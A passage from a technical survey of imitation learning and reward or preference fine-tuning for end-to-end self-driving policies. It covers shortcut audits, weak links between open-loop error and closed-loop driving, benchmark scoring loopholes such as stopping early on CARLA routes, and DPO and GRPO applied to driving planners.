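4. Calculate |action with brake light − original action| − |action with other lamp − original action|. A result well above zero means that the policy relies on the brake light.
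5. Add a pedestrian and leave the light off. A policy that has learned the real cause will brake.

The last step is needed because a policy could ignore both the light and the pedestrian. For the inertia problem, the most useful edit changes the traffic light from red to green while holding the speed at zero. Changing the speed would show less, because a good driver's use of the pedals also depends on speed. Developers can also use similar edits in training. Yang and colleagues describe CPO++, which alters a model's reasoning and perception during preference optimisation so that false correlations are less likely to mislead it.

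A flawed edit can give a false result. Manalu and colleagues discarded images in which a car had been removed but the red glare of its tail lights remained, because a model could still infer the car from the glare. A negative result can also mislead, because a policy may get the same information from another input, as PlanT 2.0 seems to have done with the speed limit.

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the test for planners that represent each road user separately. Its program deletes one road user at a time and measures how much the plan changes. It then estimates from position, speed and type whether that road user could have affected the car. If deleting an irrelevant road user changes the plan a lot, the program counts this as a shortcut.

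They applied it to SparseDrive, a planner that learned by imitation, on real recordings. On average, relevant road users moved the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. In some scenes, though, an irrelevant road user moved it as much as a relevant one. Removing the irrelevant ones changed the standard open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres, so the problem would not have shown up in those scores.

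The physical estimate can also be wrong. The program could class a parked van beside the car's path as irrelevant because the van won't hit anything. If the planner has learned to slow down there because a pedestrian might be hidden behind the van, the audit could report good driving as a shortcut.

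## Testing whether the imitation drives well

An open-loop score can hide worse faults than a shortcut. Suppose two policies each choose a steering angle ten times a second, in an ordinary car travelling at 10 metres per second, and every choice is one degree off. One policy errs alternately to the left and right, and the other always errs to the left. Both have the same average absolute error, but after two seconds without correction, the first car is about 6 centimetres off its intended line and the second is about 1.3 metres off.

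An average also doesn't show where the errors occur. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a policy can be accurate in nearly every frame and still get an important turn wrong. A recording also leaves out the controller and the chance events of a real drive, which *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists among the reasons open-loop and closed-loop results disagree.

### How weakly error predicts driving

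*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) trained 45 models in CARLA with different data, networks and losses. The models only steered, while the expert program controlled the throttle and brake. The researchers measured each model's steering error on recordings, then had it attempt 25 trips in an unfamiliar town.

Among the half of the models with the lowest error, the correlation between squared error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.54 on recordings where noise had disturbed the expert's steering, and to 0.77 when the recordings included two cameras facing 30 degrees to either side. Those side views resemble what a car sees when it has turned off course, so they partly test whether a model can recover.

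Other error measures did better on the ordinary recordings. Absolute error reached 0.61, and counting how often a model confused left, straight and right reached 0.65. Adding up errors over successive moments did not improve the result, although it should catch a constant pull to the left.

Two of the models had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. The researchers also tested whether they could use squared error to choose the best option in 12 comparisons, such as which loss or how much data to use. This method was right in six comparisons, while guessing would have been right in about four.

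In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the exercise with 82 variants of Transfuser on long CARLA routes with traffic. The correlation between left-straight-right errors and driving score was only 0.22, and no existing measure they tested exceeded 0.61. They reached 0.69 by giving more weight to moments when a model's predictions were uncertain, which they detected by running it several times with random parts switched off. A correlation of 0.69 still leaves more than half of the variation in driving scores unexplained. The new measure also has adjustable weights, so it may work less well on models it wasn't tuned for. On a radio-controlled car following a longer outdoor route, plain action error tracked the driving score better.

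### Scoring well without cameras

Researchers have often compared driving models on nuScenes, a set of labelled recordings of real driving. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received the car's past path and speed but no camera or lidar data. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of systems that used such sensor data.

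The past path came from a human driver and might have revealed part of the answer, so Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed it in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* Their network received only the car's current motion and the navigation command. They compared it with two well-known camera systems, UniAD and VAD, in versions that also received the car's motion.

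| Policy | Average displacement error | Plans that hit a road user or obstacle | Plans that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Car's motion and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

Driving straight accounts for 73.9% of the nuScenes dataset, and on a straight road the car's current motion predicts its next few seconds well. When Li and colleagues gave the driving model VAD blank images, its plans hardly got worse, but they became absurd when the researchers told it that the car was travelling at 100 metres per second. Cameras made a clear difference only to kerb collisions, a measure the researchers had added.

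*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop testing is fast and useful, and attributes results like these to the choice of scenes and measures. The kerb result partly supports this view, since a better measure did expose the network without cameras, but recorded scenes can't reveal drift, whichever ones are chosen.

### Speed and delay

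A slow computer doesn't affect the score in an open-loop test, but on the road the car keeps moving while the policy computes. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car travels 0.6 metres at 10 km/h and 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. A simulator can also hide this problem if it pauses until the policy outputs an action.

In *Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving*, Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023) tested how speed affects imitation, using one-tenth-scale cars on a 17-metre track. Models trained on fast driving couldn't drive slowly, and vice versa. A fast driver begins each turn early to allow for slipping tyres and slow steering, so a policy that copies the recorded steering at a lower speed turns too soon. Developers often begin road tests at low speed for safety, so they could reject a policy that would have driven well at its training speed.

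The researchers reduced the effect of computing delay by labelling each training image with the steering recorded slightly later. At 20 frames a second, a shift of two frames teaches the policy to act 100 milliseconds ahead. Policies that output a path are probably less affected by a change of speed, because drivers follow much the same path at any safe speed, but the car still moves along that path during the computation.

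A path can also end in the right place but have intermediate points that the controller can't follow smoothly, a weakness that recordings don't reveal. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes a way to adjust those points while keeping both ends of the path fixed. This correction was enough to win a closed-loop driving challenge in HUGSIM, the simulator built from recordings of real streets.

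Measuring delay doesn't require a car, but Yang and colleagues note that many papers don't report it. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to output, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres.

### From recordings to real roads

Each kind of test can detect faults that others miss.

| Test | Can detect | Is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Departures from the human path or from paths that experts prefer | Drift, recovery, delay and other people's reactions |
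| NAVSIM, first version | Collisions, leaving the road and slow progress within one four-second plan | Anything that depends on a second decision |
| NAVSIM, second version | Also poor recovery from small deviations | Errors that build up over many decisions |
| CARLA | Drift, getting stuck and failures on long routes, in traffic that reacts | Faults that appear only with real images or real people |
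| Reconstructed streets | Drift in scenes that look like real roads | Failures on long routes, and large deviations, where rendering is poor |
| Real roads | All of these, including delay and controller faults | Rare events, unless the car drives a very long way |

The second version of NAVSIM, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), is the hardest to classify. Before testing any policy, the software renders views around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. These views are 5 metres apart along the road and half a metre apart across it, up to 2 metres to either side. The policy makes one plan from the original images and another from each rendered view. Other vehicles respond to the car using a simple following rule, but pedestrians don't respond.

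The weight of each rendered view is proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is its distance from the end of the policy's first plan, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The final score is the first plan's score times the weighted average for the rendered views. A policy with 0.9 on the first part and 0.6 on the second therefore gets 0.54.

Cao and colleagues compared this score with the results of eight-second closed-loop simulations of 83 planners. The score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the same measure without the rendered views. Displacement error accounted for almost none. But all 83 planners received exact positions and maps, so the comparison didn't test the rendered images. It also doesn't show how well the score predicts performance on long drives or real roads. Gao and colleagues point out that the software renders the views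 in advance, so a policy never receives a view produced by its own plan.

The traffic in a full simulation can be programmed or replayed from recordings. Programmed cars react to the policy but may behave unrealistically. Replayed cars, as in *DriveE2E* (2025), behave realistically until the policy does something the original driver didn't. For example, if the policy stops early, a replayed car won't react and may drive into it.

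We can check the tests with a policy that has no cameras. If it scores nearly as well as one with cameras, a good score is little evidence that a policy responds to the road. The table compares such camera-free policies with the student from *LEAD*.

| Test | Without cameras | *LEAD* student | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo rater feedback score | 7.31 | 7.76 | 8.10 (human) |
| NAVSIM, first version | 65.6 | 86.4 | 94.5 (human) |
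| NAVSIM, second version, hard scenes | 12.7 | 31.4 | 51.3 (privileged program) |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 18 | 95 | 97 (privileged program) |

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) gives the Bench2Drive figure for a policy without cameras, the network that Zhai and colleagues introduced. The network didn't finish a single route without an infraction. UniAD, which it had beaten on nuScenes, scored 46.

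### When stopping early pays

Closed-loop scores can mislead too. If one car finishes a 10-kilometre CARLA route but hits three vehicles, and another hits one vehicle and stops halfway, the car that stopped scores higher under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, because the penalties multiply. Under version 2.1, which CARLA has used since March 2025, the car that finished scores higher.

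| Score | Full route, three collisions | Half the route, one collision |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 | 100 × 0.6³ = 21.6 | 50 × 0.6 = 30 |
| Version 2.1 | 100 / (1 + 3 × 0.7) = 32.3 | 50 / (1 + 0.7) = 29.4 |
| Distance-normalised | 100 × 0.6^(3/10) = 85.8 | 50 × 0.6^(1/5) = 45.1 |

Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out how far a car should drive to exploit the old formula. If infractions occur at a steady rate, the expected score after completing a share x of a route of L kilometres is

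100 · x · I^(xL),

where I is the penalty factor for an average kilometre. Their policy had an I of about 0.43 on routes of about 10.3 kilometres, so its expected score peaked after only 1.18 kilometres. When they made the car stop early in CARLA's Town13, it completed 11% of the average route instead of 69%, and its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. None of the leading entries they listed from CARLA's official leaderboard completed more than 18.1%.

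Their distance-normalised score multiplies route completion by I, which measures infractions per kilometre. Driving further at the same infraction rate leaves I unchanged and always raises the score. On very long routes, they also made the penalties harsher by multiplying each penalty factor by 0.2, to keep the scores in a familiar range.

Version 2.1 also rewards continuing when infractions occur at a steady rate, but it can still reward stopping if the worst part of the route comes last. A car that stops halfway with no infractions scores 50, while one that finishes with two vehicle collisions in the second half scores 41.7. CARLA advises against comparing results from the two versions. In the earlier example, the same driving scores 32.3 under version 2.1 and 21.6 under the other version.

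### Crowded scores

Many recent policies score nearly the same on NAVSIM. Yang and colleagues collected scores on its first version for 21 policies that were trained by imitation and then trained further, and 19 of them scored between 88.7 and 91.7. Harder scenes can separate policies with similar scores. EponaV2 and SpanVLA scored 90.4 and 90.3 on the first version, but 52.0 and 40.1 on the hard scenes of the second.

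Three of the 21 also have results on Bench2Drive, where the order changes.

| Method | NAVSIM, first version | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 65.0 | 40% |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 62.0 | 31% |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 78.8 | 58% |

EvaDrive matched the human drivers' paths on NAVSIM but failed most of the short CARLA routes. The two benchmarks use different images and training data, so part of the gap may reflect how well each method suits CARLA. The turning test by Gao and colleagues avoids this problem by running released models in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. In that test too, good NAVSIM plans for turns did not carry over to closed-loop driving.

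*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), on moving released models to new vehicles, cites similar findings, including score gains that reversed when the plan was carried out differently. A small lead on NAVSIM is therefore weak evidence of better driving, though a very low score is still a good reason to reject a policy.

### What real roads can show

Of the systems Yang and colleagues survey, HDP, DriveAnchor and RAD-2 have results from real vehicles. The cars, sensors, situations and measures all differ, so the results can't be used to rank the systems.

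Developers' own records have a different limitation. The distance NVIDIA's PilotNet drove between human takeovers rose about fiftyfold, which shows that a system built on imitation can become much better on real roads. But the team changed the labels, outputs and other parts of the system along the way, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from any one change in training.

Regulators' records are more useful for finding faults than for explaining them. For example, the complaints and crash reports in the US investigation of Tesla can't be used to calculate a failure rate without the total distance driven. Supervising drivers may also have prevented other failures. A complaint isn't enough to determine whether a fault came from copied human behaviour, poor perception, later training or the controller. To attribute a difference to the training method, researchers would need to compare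 two policies that differ only in their training, driving the same cars on similar roads under the same rules for takeovers.

Showing that takeovers or crashes are rare would also take a lot of driving. If a car covers D kilometres without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event's rate is about 3/D per kilometre. Showing that takeovers happen less than once in 500 kilometres therefore requires about 1,500 kilometres without one. For crashes that happen less than once in a million kilometres, the distance is about three million kilometres. A major software update can make the distance driven before it less relevant.

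### A minimum test plan

A developer who wants to claim that one imitation method drives better than another should at least do the following:

1. **Use several seeds.** Train each method at least three times, because the seed alone can change which one looks better. Repeat the drives as well. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that identical agents could differ by more than one point on CARLA's leaderboard, when only 1.3 points separated the top two entries.
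2. **Test in unseen places.** Keep whole towns out of the training data. The *LEAD* student lost almost three-quarters of its normalised score when the test town was new to it.
3. **Include long routes.** HiP-AD, a camera-based system, narrowly beat SimLingo on Bench2Drive's short routes, by 86.8 to 85.1. On the longer routes of Longest6 v2, it lost by 7 to 22.
4. **Repeat rare events.** A policy that fails one time in five has a 33% chance of passing all five of Bench2Drive's routes for a given situation. With 14 attempts, the chance of a perfect record falls to about 4%.
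5. **Count each kind of violation separately.** Under CARLA's current formula, a car that hits one pedestrian and a car that runs four stop signs both score 50 if they finish the route. Report pedestrian collisions, vehicle collisions, red lights and other violations per kilometre, alongside the share of the route completed.

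## Training against a reward model or preferences

Developers who can count a policy's collisions and red-light violations can also use those counts to train it, by turning them into a reward for each plan it produces. A path that clips a parked van can then receive a lower reward than a safe path, even if the safe path is farther from the expert's.

### Where the reward comes from

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same demonstrations as cloning, but uses them to fit a function R(o, y) that scores a path y for an observation o. Aurora uses the maximum-entropy version, in which the probability that an expert drives a path rises exponentially with its reward:

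p(y | o) = exp(R(o, y)) / Σ exp(R(o, y′)).

The sum runs over all candidate paths y′, and training adjusts R to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. If there are only two candidates and their rewards differ by 2, the path with the higher reward has a probability of 88%.

With a fixed list of candidates, this amounts to cloning with cross-entropy. A high reward means only that experts often drive this way in such a scene, so their bad habits carry over too. A separate scorer is useful because it can rank paths from any source, and a developer can combine its scores with rules. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) presented the first such planner to drive a car in dense city traffic. The planner generates varied paths, removes unsafe ones with a simple filter and scores the rest. *DriveIRL* (Phan-Minh, Howington and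 colleagues, 2023) reports training the scorer on more than 500 hours of expert driving. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also from Motional, used a tree search to find the safe candidates.

Human comparisons can also supply a reward. A rater watches two drives, A and B, and picks the better one. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), which applies this method to ethical choices in driving, uses the standard Bradley–Terry formula:

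P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% probability, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them. Training minimises −log of the probability assigned to the rater's actual choice.

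Developers can also write the reward as rules for collisions, progress and comfort, as in the NAVSIM score. The rules have to balance one another. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that training with only a collision penalty produced a car that barely moved. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a policy trained only on safety terms scored 72.0 on the second version of NAVSIM's measure, and adding a progress term raised the score to 82.4.

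Learned reward models are functions fitted to demonstrations or comparisons. A hand-written formula is not a learned reward model, although a network can be trained to predict its output. *DriveReward* (2026) compares the rule-based NAVSIM score, a network's prediction of that score, and a mixture that adds predicted scores for following commands and obeying the law.

Aurora combines all three sources. Its scorer learns mainly from expert driving, and people label preferences in simulated scenes that experts rarely encounter. Programmers write firm rules, such as never leaving the roadway, for rare events like a wrong-way driver on a motorway. The company's account includes no test results.

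### Staying close to the cloned policy

The usual penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, π_ref, is part of the objective. Training looks for the new policy π that maximises

average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If training could reach the exact optimum, the new probabilities would be

π*(y | o) = π_ref(y | o) · exp(R(o, y) / β) / Z,

with Z chosen to make them add up to 1. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, the oncoming lane is clear, and β is 0.5.

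| Manoeuvre | Cloned probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward / 0.5) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Pass now | 0.25 | 1 | 1.85 | 0.69 |
| Creep forward, then pass | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Creeping forward has a higher reward than waiting, but its probability hardly changes because passing gains so much more. The probability of passing would rise only to 0.29 with β at 5, but would exceed 0.99 with β at 0.1, where any error in the reward would have far more influence.

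A manoeuvre with a cloned probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies by the cloned probability. Very rare manoeuvres have a similar problem in practice. If reversing away from the van had a probability of one in a million and a reward of 10, the formula would raise its probability above 0.99. But a training program that samples eight manoeuvres at a time would almost never sample this one, so its reward would not affect training.

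### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

R(o, y) = β · log(π*(y | o) / π_ref(y | o)) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every manoeuvre in a scene, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. The loss, which Yang and colleagues give for driving, then contains only probabilities:

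−log σ( β · [log(π_θ(y_w | o) / π_ref(y_w | o)) − log(π_θ(y_l | o) / π_ref(y_l | o))] ).

Here y_w is the preferred path and y_l the rejected one. In the van example, the probability of passing rose from 0.25 to 0.69 and that of waiting fell from 0.70 to 0.26. Putting these into the square brackets and multiplying by 0.5 gives 1, which is the difference between the two paths' rewards.

DPO is simpler than training two models, but its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected manoeuvres change relative to each other. The loss can therefore fall even if the preferred manoeuvre becomes less likely. For example, if raters prefer passing to waiting, and training lowers the probability of passing from 0.25 to 0.20 and of waiting from 0.70 to 0.07, the loss falls even though most of the probability has moved to creeping forward, which no rater judged. Some developers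 add a second loss to prevent this.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives two reasons to keep a separate reward model. The model can score new attempts without a person judging each one, and developers can check whether a failure comes from the reward or from a policy that fails to achieve that reward.

### TrajHF

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used driver feedback to make a planner more aggressive. Their method, TrajHF, starts from a diffusion policy cloned from up to 6 million samples of ordinary driving recorded by Li Auto.

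The team first tried labelling driving styles by hand, but this was inefficient, so they turned to moments when drivers had taken over from the car. They sorted these takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to write rules or train models to find other scenes that reveal a driver's style, such as overtaking in the opposite lane. Software then selected the frames in which the driver began a significant action, and people checked a random sample. The final set had 4,489 clips of aggressive driving.

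For each scene in these clips, the policy generates eight four-second paths. The reward is higher the closer a path is to the recorded one, with the average distance and the distance at the end counting equally. The training program then compares each reward rₖ with the rest of its group:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes paths with a positive Aₖ more likely and those with a negative Aₖ less likely. This method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is now common in driving. *DIVER* (2025) combines it with the KL penalty. TrajHF uses a small cloning loss on the original policy's outputs for the same purpose as that penalty.

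TrajHF uses human feedback to select which recordings the policy copies, and its reward measures how closely the policy copies them. Despite its name, it has no learned reward model and doesn't train on comparisons.

Five professional annotators compared the trained policies with the original on 199 clips, without knowing which policy produced which path. They judged only which path better matched the aggressive style, and could declare a tie.

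| Measure | Original policy | More cloning on the aggressive clips | TrajHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean displacement error, aggressive clips | 1.49 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Mean displacement error, ordinary clips | 1.04 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| Diversity of paths, aggressive clips | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Judged as good as the original or better | – | 65% | 75% |

The ratings are hard to interpret because ties count in a policy's favour. A policy that always tied with the original would score 100%, and the 75% score means raters preferred the original in about a quarter of cases. The team had also chosen clips on which the original clearly missed the requested style. The lower displacement error is unsurprising because the reward measures nearly the same thing.

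Diversity stayed at 0.36 with the cloning loss at a weight of 0.1 but fell to 0.25 without it, which shows the effect of the penalty. The tests on Li Auto's clips did not measure collisions, which matter because in one example the trained policy moved into the opposite lane to get around vulnerable road users. The team also reports a NAVSIM score of 94.0, but that score is for the underlying planner, which chose from 100 candidate paths, and does not measure the effect of the preference training.

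### Drive My Way

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted a policy to individual drivers. Thirty drivers answered a questionnaire about their background and habits, then drove 20 scenarios in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals. One network converts a driver's answers into a vector, and another does the same for recordings of their driving. Training moves the two vectors from the same driver closer together and those from different drivers further apart, so a new driver only needs to answer the questionnaire.

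The policy starts from SimLingo and adds small adjustments to speed and steering. At each moment, it tries four adjustments, and GRPO rewards those closest to what the driver did. To teach the policy to distinguish between drivers, the researchers also trained it on the same scenes with the profile of the least similar driver. They had no recording of that driver in the same situation, so they estimated the driver's action by scaling the original action by the ratio of the two drivers' average actions.

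A second reward handles instructions such as "I'm late for work":

w_s · safety + w_e · efficiency + w_c · comfort.

A large language model proposes the weights, the preferred speed and the minimum safety margin for each instruction and scene, and experts review these values. An aggressive instruction raises the weight on efficiency and allows smaller margins.

The researchers trained the policy on 25 drivers and held out five. To measure how well it matched individual drivers, they grouped the drivers by their recordings and counted how often the policy's driving fell into the right group. It did on 92% of test routes for two drivers from the training set and on 83% for two held-out drivers. An earlier method scored 25% to 58%. Ten people also rated how closely the policy resembled each driver, with averages from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10.

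With 12 routes per driver, 92% means 11 correct and 83% means 10. The measure also can't show whether the policy distinguishes two people in the same group. The changing weights produced most of the 25% speed gap between aggressive and conservative instructions on Bench2Drive, since the speeds were almost equal when the researchers fixed all three weights. The driving score was 79.5 under aggressive instructions and 82.7 under conservative ones.

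All of this was done in a simulator. The method also assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive, but someone who drives confidently may be nervous as a passenger.

### Rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined hand-written reward functions from published research. For nine of these functions, they could compare the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher total.

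A reward function can easily rank crashing above staying parked. Suppose a car gets 1 point per kilometre and loses 5 for a crash. If it crashes halfway through a 20-kilometre trip, it scores 10 − 5 = 5 points, while a parked car scores 0. Raising the penalty to 100 corrects the order, but a car that crashes once every 100 kilometres still scores the same as a parked one.

Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for all nine rewards. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still break even. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

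Current rewards avoid the crudest version of this error. NAVSIM, for example, gives a score of zero for an at-fault collision with another road user. But these rewards can still rank a plan that is too risky above a safe one. Across many similar scenes, a plan that is otherwise perfect but has a 5% chance of such a collision averages 0.95, while a completely safe plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92.

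Researchers sometimes keep collision penalties low because a heavy penalty may teach a beginner policy not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, which cloning can provide, or gradually raising the penalty to its proper value. They also recommend rewarding outcomes instead of habits. At least 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed rewarded habits, such as staying in the same lane. A reward for staying in lane can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian.

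Learned rewards need the same checks, because there is no obvious way to evaluate one without already knowing the right answer. A developer can at least test whether a learned reward ranks clear cases correctly, for example by scoring a parked car above a crash.

### Gains in the score, losses outside it

A policy can raise a composite score by improving the easiest parts while behaviour outside the score gets worse. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied ReCogDrive, a driving model trained by behavioural cloning and later on the first NAVSIM score. Reward training added 4.1 to 4.8 points, mainly because more plans stayed on the road and made more progress. But a score for consistency between consecutive plans, which the reward didn't include, fell from above 85 to below 28.

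Reward training also undid some of the model's resistance to poor images. A version cloned partly from blurred and darkened images lost only 0.4 points on such images, but after standard reward training it lost 0.8 points. On blurred images, the policy kept making progress but left smaller safety margins.

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that the first NAVSIM score can't detect. They shifted plans sideways so that the car drove the wrong way, and kept 42 pairs of original and shifted plans that matched on the scored terms. In the shifted plans, the car travelled an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, but the scores changed by only about 0.002 points out of 100.

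NAVSIM's controller smooths the plans it carries out, which can hide other faults. After reward training, the smaller ReCogDrive model's peak planned acceleration rose from 1.1 to 2.8 metres per second squared, while the simulated car's rose only from 0.9 to 1.2. Zhu and colleagues then tested the model in a simulator where it replanned every half-second. With the smoothing controller, reward training raised its score from 58 to 80. When the car followed each plan exactly, reward training lowered the score from 69 to 45.

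Scores based on human ratings have loopholes too. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that Waymo's rater feedback score checks a path only at three and five seconds, so the path can drift between those times. The score also uses whichever rated path gives the best result, so a policy can learn to aim for the easiest one. The study's training reward checks the path once per second and averages over the rated paths, with weights that the policy can't influence. The study still uses the standard score for testing.

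Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, make it harder for progress to compensate for danger by adding the logarithms of the scores:

ω₁ log(imitation) + ω₂ log(collision) + ω₃ log(road) + ω₄ log(A).

Here A is NAVSIM's weighted average of progress, time margin and comfort. With equal weights ω, a predicted collision score of 0.01 instead of 1 lowers the total by 4.6 points, while doubling progress raises it by at most 0.7. This doesn't help with behaviour that no term measures, so the developer has to add a term for it. Zhu and colleagues found that TOAD, which searches for high-scoring plans while driving, followed the correct direction slightly more often when its target score included direction.

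Some models improve without obvious trade-offs. NoRD, which selects from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, gained 10.8 points and planned smoother paths. Its cloned version had scored only 73.8, which left more room for improvement. The study didn't isolate the effect of the fixed set.

### Noisy and narrow raters

Raters may have to choose between drives that are equally good. *DriveJudge* (2026) gives the example of a car that creeps forward and one that stays still, both safely. If many people judge the pair and split evenly, the Bradley–Terry formula fits the split by giving both drives equal rewards. A single label looks like a real preference, and DPO can keep lowering its loss by pushing the probabilities of the two drives further apart. *DriveJudge* removes such pairs from an existing dataset, and TrajHF's evaluation let raters declare a tie.

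People can also judge the same drive differently depending on how much they trust the car. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes pairs in which one car stays behind a slow vehicle and the other legally overtakes it. A rater who doubts that the car can return to its lane safely has reason to choose the one that stays behind. Telling raters what the car can do should reduce this disagreement, but it won't settle how much risk is acceptable to save a few seconds.

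A larger set of labels doesn't necessarily represent more viewpoints. The dataset that *DriveJudge* cleaned comes from *DriveCritic* (2025), which used GPT-5 to label part of its training data, so a judge trained on that data partly learns GPT-5's opinions. TrajHF's five raters all label driving styles professionally. Knox and colleagues list pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives. Recruiting some of them as raters would broaden the feedback, but someone would still have to decide how much each opinion counts, a question that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* explicitly leaves open.

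### Candidates too alike to learn from

A policy that has learned to imitate precisely may produce eight almost identical paths for the same scene. If their rewards are equal, every advantage Aₖ in GRPO is zero and the policy learns nothing from that scene. *Expand and Prune* (2025) reports that rewards also cluster in generative models outside driving, and *MotionGRPO* (2026) describes the same problem in reconstructing human movement.

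The formula for Aₖ divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a trivial difference in reward can change the policy as much as an important one. For example, rewards of 0.900, 0.900, 0.900 and 0.901 produce the same values of Aₖ as 0, 0, 0 and 1. A developer can skip groups whose rewards barely differ, but the policy then learns nothing from those scenes.

Similar paths can also receive very different scores, for example when one stays just inside the road edge and the other crosses it. Fu and colleagues sampled six plans per scene and measured how much the score rose when they always picked the best. For one model, 42% of the gain came from 1.2% of scenes, in which the best and worst plans were within a metre of each other but their scores differed by at least 50 points.

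DPO also learns little from pairs of nearly identical paths. Chen and colleagues label paths individually instead of comparing them in pairs. They take the quarter of candidate paths closest to the expert's and label each as desirable, undesirable or in between, according to its reward.

Planners with a separate path generator, such as Aurora's, can produce different manoeuvres by design, so their scorer can compare waiting with passing even if a cloned policy would nearly always wait. This helps only if the scorer is reliable on manoeuvres that are rare in its training data.

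## Measured comparisons of imitation and reward training

To measure what a reward adds to imitation, researchers need to compare policies trained on the same recordings, with the same inputs and network, that differ only in the training signal. No driving study described here fully meets that standard, but several come close enough to be informative.

### A safety reward for hard scenes

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined behavioural cloning with reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 miles of Waymo's driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, uses two networks. A critic estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and the policy learns to maximise

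expected future reward + λ · log π(expert's action | observation),

plus a term that keeps its actions varied. The second part is ordinary cloning, and λ sets its weight. Where recordings are plentiful, both parts guide the policy. Where there are none, only the reward does.

The researchers wrote the reward as a rule:

min(d − 1, 0) + max(min(e − 1, 0), −2).

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is how far the car is inside the road edge, which is negative once it has left the road. Suppose an expert passes a parked van with 40 centimetres to spare. The reward at that moment is −0.6, compared with −1 for hitting the van and −0.1 for passing half a metre farther away. The wider path therefore gets a higher reward than the expert's own. But a car standing still in an empty part of the road gets zero, the maximum, so the policy has to learn from the demonstrations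 that it should move.

To find hard scenes, the researchers trained a classifier to predict where an existing Waymo planner would have a collision or a near miss. They trained each of four kinds of policy three times on the hardest 10% of scenes. One kind, MGAIL, is an imitation method in which the policy practises in the simulator and learns to make its driving hard to distinguish from the recordings. A failure is any collision or departure from the road within a ten-second scene.

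| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress compared with the human driver, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL (imitation in closed loop) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
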